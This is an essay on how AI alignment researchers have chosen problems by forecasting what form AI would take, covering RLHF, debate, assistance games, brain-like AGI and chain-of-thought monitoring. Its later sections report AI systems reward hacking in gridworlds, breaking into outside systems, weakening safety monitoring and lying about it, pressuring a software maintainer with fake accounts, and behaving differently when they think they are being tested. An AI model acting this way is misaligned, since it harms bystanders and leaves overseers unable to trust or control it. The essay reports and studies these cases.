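| Debate, 2018 | two AI systems that argue in front of a judge | the format suited language models, which took years to become good enough |
| Visible Thoughts, 2021 | a storyteller that runs a text adventure | the aim carried over, but the training data didn't |

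Preference learning did best because it depends so little on what form the product takes. It only requires that someone can judge which of two results is better, and people can compare two letters as easily as two backflips.

In an assistance game, a person and an assistant share a goal, but only the person knows what it is. The assistant has to work it out from what the person does, so it has good reason to ask questions and no reason to deceive. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) note in *AssistanceZero* that earlier experiments had about ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons on a small grid. Their assistant helps build a house in Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. It gains a point for each correct block and loses one for each mistake. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early blocks were wrong.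 A method that also predicts the person's next moves worked much better, cutting the actions a simulated builder needed from 200 to 158. When a real player broke one block off a wall that was too high, the assistant lowered the rest of it. But Laidlaw and colleagues only sketch how this might work for language models, nine years after the idea got its current form.

A gridworld is a tiny board on which an agent moves one square at a time. DeepMind researchers built a set of them in 2017, several with a visible score and a hidden one that measures what the designer wanted. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the boards into text and gave them to language models. On one board, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes but can also step on a square that makes every tomato look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 on the visible score and 3.4 on the hidden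 one. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models with reinforcement learning, the gap widened.

The prompts left out the goal, so a model could hardly know that it was cheating, which makes this less alarming than it sounds. On a racetrack board, GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off one square to collect points. Another model drove proper laps and earned more of the visible points (24.1 against 9.4), so the loop was poor play as much as cheating. One reassuring result was also an accident, because the model that let itself be switched off had mistaken the off switch for an object to pick up.

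Work on debate shows that researchers can correctly guess what form AI will take and still be early. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue over a question in front of a human judge. Language models couldn't yet argue well, so the experiment used pictures of handwritten digits and a program as the judge. The judge saw only six pixels of each picture, and its accuracy rose from 59% to 89% when two debaters chose them. Christiano had expected this sort of work to become interesting with a mid-sized version of GPT-3, but he later said the models had needed to be about 100 times larger.

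The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, came very close with its Visible Thoughts project. MIRI (2021) wanted to know whether a language model would be easier to understand if it wrote down its thoughts before each output. It offered $200,000 for the first samples of training data and another $1 million for producing them at scale. Authors would run text adventures and write down what they were thinking, for example that a character knows who is shouting but doesn't know about the zombie. The model's operators would be able to read its thoughts and edit them to change the story, while players would see only the story. MIRI estimated that it needed about 30 million words, which would take one author 20 years to write.

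MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that the project was closing. Four months later OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 and kept the raw reasoning hidden from users. MIRI had chosen an important property and had even guessed who would see it. It was wrong about the product, and about needing authors to write the thoughts by hand, since OpenAI used reinforcement learning instead.

### Did anyone list the problems of chat?

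Chat assistants have problems that a cleaning robot doesn't. They flatter users, which researchers call sycophancy. Some users become emotionally attached to them. An assistant that reads web pages may obey instructions that a stranger has hidden there, as though they came from its user.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists none of these among its five headings. But sycophancy fits easily under its heading of reward hacking, alongside the paper's example of a robot that switches off its cameras. In September 2021, Cotra warned more specifically about "sycophants", models that would do whatever earned people's approval.

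Researchers had also thought about hidden instructions in a general way. In one of the 2017 gridworlds, an opponent hides the reward where it expects the agent not to look, so researchers knew that somebody might tamper with an agent's surroundings. But an attack using hidden instructions depends on a system that takes instructions in the same language as the text it reads, and it had no common name until September 2022, when people began to call it "prompt injection".

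The lists of alignment problems largely missed emotional attachment. Weizenbaum had seen signs of it in the 1960s, and Kurzweil and Kokotajlo both predicted relationships with chatbots. A DeepMind catalogue of 21 risks from language models, published in December 2021, included the related risk that people might trust a humanlike system too much. Alignment researchers were asking what a machine would try to do, but attachment depends more on who is using it, for how long and in what mood, so it was hard to foresee without some idea of the product.

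### Study the systems at hand

Christiano argued for this approach in November 2016. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that developers would build human-level AI without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence, and that this possibility should get the largest share of alignment research. He wrote that such AI, if it comes at all, is more likely to come soon, when researchers will have had little time to prepare. He guessed that an hour of work might be ten times more valuable if AI arrived within 15 years than if it arrived later.

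Christiano also had an answer for people who wanted to wait until they knew what AI would look like. If there are several possible designs, each needs its own solution, and the most likely has probability *p*, then a researcher who works on that design now has a chance *p* of working on the right one. Knowing the right design would therefore make the first hours of work at most 1/*p* times as valuable. If *p* is 25%, waiting can make an hour at most four times as useful, and the researcher loses the years spent waiting. A reader objected that a whole field would spread its effort over several designs, which is true, but Christiano was only asking how to spend the next hour of work.

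Christiano's picture of the future was partly wrong. He imagined reinforcement learning running a profit-seeking company with no human employees, but the first mass product was a chatbot. His choice to work on human feedback still proved useful because it didn't depend on AI taking the form he imagined.

In 2022 Karnofsky proposed nearcasting, a related exercise in which researchers imagine that AI able to transform the world arrives soon, in a world much like today's, and ask what everyone should do. His example was an invented company, Magma, that trains its AI with human feedback and can delay a release by 6 to 24 months for safety. Researchers can repeat the exercise every few years to see which advice keeps changing. Karnofsky said he trusted predictions about what technology will be able to do at a given price more than predictions about which products people will use. Nearcasting lets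 researchers avoid many predictions about products.

Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, told Wiblin in an interview that safety research used to be largely theory but now includes concrete work for people with almost any skill. That is an advantage, although someone who works at an AI company is likely to think its systems are worth studying.

One objection is that a solution for today's systems may fail on more capable ones. A MIRI agenda led by Taylor (2016) rejected methods as long-term solutions if they work only because a system hasn't discovered some fact or thought of some strategy. Others at MIRI doubted that anyone could align AI built with current methods. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that no solution exists, but that strong evidence of this would be useful because it might persuade developers to slow down.

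### Did RLHF research speed up the race?

Another objection is that research on current systems makes them more useful, and so brings more dangerous ones sooner. Soon after ChatGPT came out, Christiano (2023) defended his early work against this charge in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers had to try the simple method before they could study where it fails, and that companies would have adopted it anyway. He guessed that all his work on RLHF and language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

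Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought the harm was much greater. In his view, ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and done as much for AI as $10 billion of extra investment, mostly because of RLHF. Christiano thought it mattered more that ChatGPT was built for conversation, that anyone could easily use it, and that the public hadn't noticed how good the models had become. He thought training on well-written sample conversations instead would have had a very similar effect.

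Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first seemed. Habryka put total investment in AI for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano accepted. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought this money would go more directly into building AGI. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, or roughly four to eight weeks on his figures.

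The evidence about RLHF was thin. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's hostile chatbot Sydney, which the company had apparently trained without RLHF. Others replied that Microsoft might have trained it badly. Christiano had seen only modest differences between an OpenAI model trained on highly rated examples and its successor, which used RLHF. Another commenter suggested that RLHF helps more with avoiding terrible replies than with writing good ones. If so, Habryka and Christiano both had a point, because a company deciding whether to open a chatbot to the public worries most about its worst replies.

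ChatGPT's history supports Christiano's view on access, since developers had used similar models for months without much public excitement. It also suggests that some company would have used RLHF before long. One critic of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* concluded that inevitable work must be neutral. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, or differently, matters a lot. He is right, but doing the work sooner or differently can change its harms as well as its benefits.

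Choosing research by forecasting products has a drawback, because an accurate forecast leads to work that companies can sell. MIRI worried that visible thoughts would make models more capable, and it tried to run the project privately before it announced the prizes.

### Prepare for something else

Some researchers try to do work that will remain valid whatever form AI takes. Agent foundations, for example, uses mathematics to study reasoning and goals in general. In 2016 MIRI announced logical induction, a method for giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. A good reasoner might give a 10% chance that some distant digit of pi is a 7, then revise that probability once it has calculated the digit. The method doesn't depend on whether the reasoner is a robot or a chat assistant.

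MIRI hedged by adding a second agenda, which *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* describes, for the case where advanced AI resembles the machine learning of 2016. Neither agenda led to a solution that satisfied MIRI. It later made public communication and policy its top priority because it had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time (MIRI 2024). The theory may still be correct and useful one day. But researchers who avoid assumptions about the form of future AI give up most of their chances to test ideas on real systems, so they can go wrong for years without finding out.

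Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies the brain, instead bets on a particular form of AI that most of his colleagues ignore. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that language models will never become superintelligent, but that another kind of AI, closer to the human brain, eventually will. His main evidence is the brain. People can found companies and fly to the moon without first learning from a library's worth of text, and a fairly small genome is enough to specify the brain's learning method. He therefore thinks a simpler and much more powerful method has yet to be found.

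If Byrnes is right, researchers will get very little warning. He guesses that this kind of AI could train on about one gaming graphics card, and that getting from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would take at most 30 person-years. He puts that step at no more than two years and expects nobody to release a product along the way. Alignment researchers would have to start work while the new method was still good only for toy demonstrations.

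Byrnes answers several objections:

- If such a method existed, somebody would have found it. He replies that simple ideas can go unnoticed for a long time, and mentions wheels on suitcases.
- Language models will become superintelligent first. He doesn't believe it, but encourages others to plan for it.
- It would just be another kind of machine learning. He replies that different kinds can differ enormously in how dangerous they are.
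- Language models will discover the new method themselves. He expects them to help only as ordinary research tools do, and adds that the world after the discovery is what worries him anyway.

His reply about research tools has held up least well. He used the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, as an example of a problem that can stay unsolved despite a large prize. In November 2026, mathematicians proved it with the help of AI. That goes well beyond what a search engine or a code library does. It doesn't refute him, though, because his own test is whether AI can found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue with no human help.

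*Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* was prompted by the interviewer's surprise at how capable and friendly Claude Code was, but Byrnes still expected a qualitatively different next generation of AI. A summary of his revised course, *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, likewise concludes that recent progress leaves the problem unsolved. His theory predicts that the dangerous kind of AI will look unimpressive until very late, so good behaviour from today's products is only weak evidence against it. That makes the theory hard to test, which is a reason to be wary of it. But Byrnes estimates that over 95% of the field works on language models, so even someone who gives him a 10% chance of being right might want a few more people working on the safety of the kind of AI he expects.

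### Influence what gets built

Forecasting the form AI will take matters less to researchers who can change it. Karnofsky predicted tools and Drexler predicted services, and both were partly recommending those forms. The recommendation with the most support now is AI that reasons in language people can read.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by a group that includes researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, calls readable reasoning "A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" in its subtitle. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains both the opportunity and its fragility. On a hard enough task, a model has to write out its reasoning to succeed, so people can check the text for signs that it means to misbehave. But developers could lose this ability by changing the rewards used in training or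 by adopting designs that reason in numbers instead of words.

The same paper proposes two easy measurements. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text includes everything needed to reach the answer. If an agent's notes on booking a hotel compare three prices clearly but leave out why it rejected the cheapest, the notes are legible but have poor coverage. A company could measure each new model this way and reconsider a design that lowers the scores.

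Alignment researchers can probably influence a design most easily before the industry settles on it, and the design of agents isn't settled yet. They have had this kind of influence before, when they helped create both RLHF and the helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

Competition is the main difficulty. Christiano worried in 2016 that if companies all agreed to use restricted systems, a few would break the agreement to get ahead. Most companies might resist reasoning in numbers if it were only slightly cheaper than reasoning in text, but they probably wouldn't if it were ten times cheaper. Readable text might also leave out what matters. Nate Soares of MIRI launched Visible Thoughts while saying that he had little hope for plans that rely on people understanding an AI's thoughts. These researchers also still need to forecast which property will be worth protecting.

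### An example with numbers

Suppose a researcher has to choose between two projects. Project A studies today's chat assistants and agents. It is worth 10 if this form of AI lasts and 1 if it doesn't. Project B is more general and is worth 5 either way. If *p* is the probability that today's form lasts, the expected value of A is

10*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 9*p*

A is worth more than 5 when *p* is above 4/9, or about 44%. If *p* is 60%, A is worth 6.4 and is the better choice, but if *p* is 30%, A is worth only 3.7 and B is better.

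The invented values matter as much as the forecast. Each row below changes one assumption about A.

| Assumption | A is better when *p* is above |
|---|---|
| The original example | 44% |
| Much of A carries over to a new form, so it is worth 4 instead of 1 | 17% |
| A also speeds up a dangerous race, which costs 3 if the form lasts | 67% |
| Companies would do four-fifths of A anyway | never |

The history of preference learning supports the second row, and Habryka's criticism supports the third. The last row gives the simplest argument for unusual research. If companies will do most of the work themselves, an outsider who joins in adds at most 2 points, however long the form lasts.

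A field can split its budget between the two projects. Suppose half the budget achieves 70% of what the full budget would achieve on a project, because people do the easiest parts first. At *p* = 4/9, spending everything on either project is worth 5, but spending half on each is worth 3.5 + 3.5 = 7. With these numbers, an even split beats funding one project whenever *p* is above about 13%. Researchers can therefore disagree quite a lot about the future and still agree to divide the field's effort. An individual may do better by specialising, since it takes years to become good at either kind of work.

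The example leaves out lead time. If B takes ten years and the form of AI changes within two, as Byrnes expects, switching from A to B after the change would be too late. The example also leaves out what people learn from systems in use. Somebody working on A may discover a problem that was on nobody's list, as happened with emotional attachment, and that could change which projects are worth doing. The need to start B early therefore has to be weighed against what working on A would teach, and both are hard to quantify.

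### What 2026 adds

Today's form is already changing, in part because agents now work in large teams. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had spent 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. On the whole, this supports studying current systems, because the agents are still trained on text, instructions and rewards. But a researcher who has only studied one assistant talking to one user may miss errors that spread as agents pass work to each other. The change also gives some support to the third position, since developers can still decide whether agents must communicate in language that people can read.

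Companies now also keep some of their strongest models to themselves. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A powerful system that a few operators question in private is closer to Bostrom's oracle than ChatGPT was. Keeping models private also makes the first position harder for outsiders, because they can't study those models. They can do theory, which doesn't require access, or press for rules that would give them access. METR got internal data for its November assessment of Anthropic, but the company redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

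Agents have also caused trouble on real systems. By September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In October, OpenAI described two agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so.

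Most of this resembles problems on the 2016 list. The agents did damage on the way to a goal, and they carried habits from one setting into another where those habits were dangerous, like the robot that moves from an office to a factory. Research on boxing also looks more relevant than it did in 2023, when companies were deliberately connecting chatbots to the web. These cases support work on problems that many forms of AI share. They also support the first position, since people learned the details only by running real agents.

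A July test by the UK AI Security Institute gives a reason for caution about both. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model its target was a real person with no part in the test. The model attacked just as often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested, so their better results may partly reflect how they behave when they think they are being tested.
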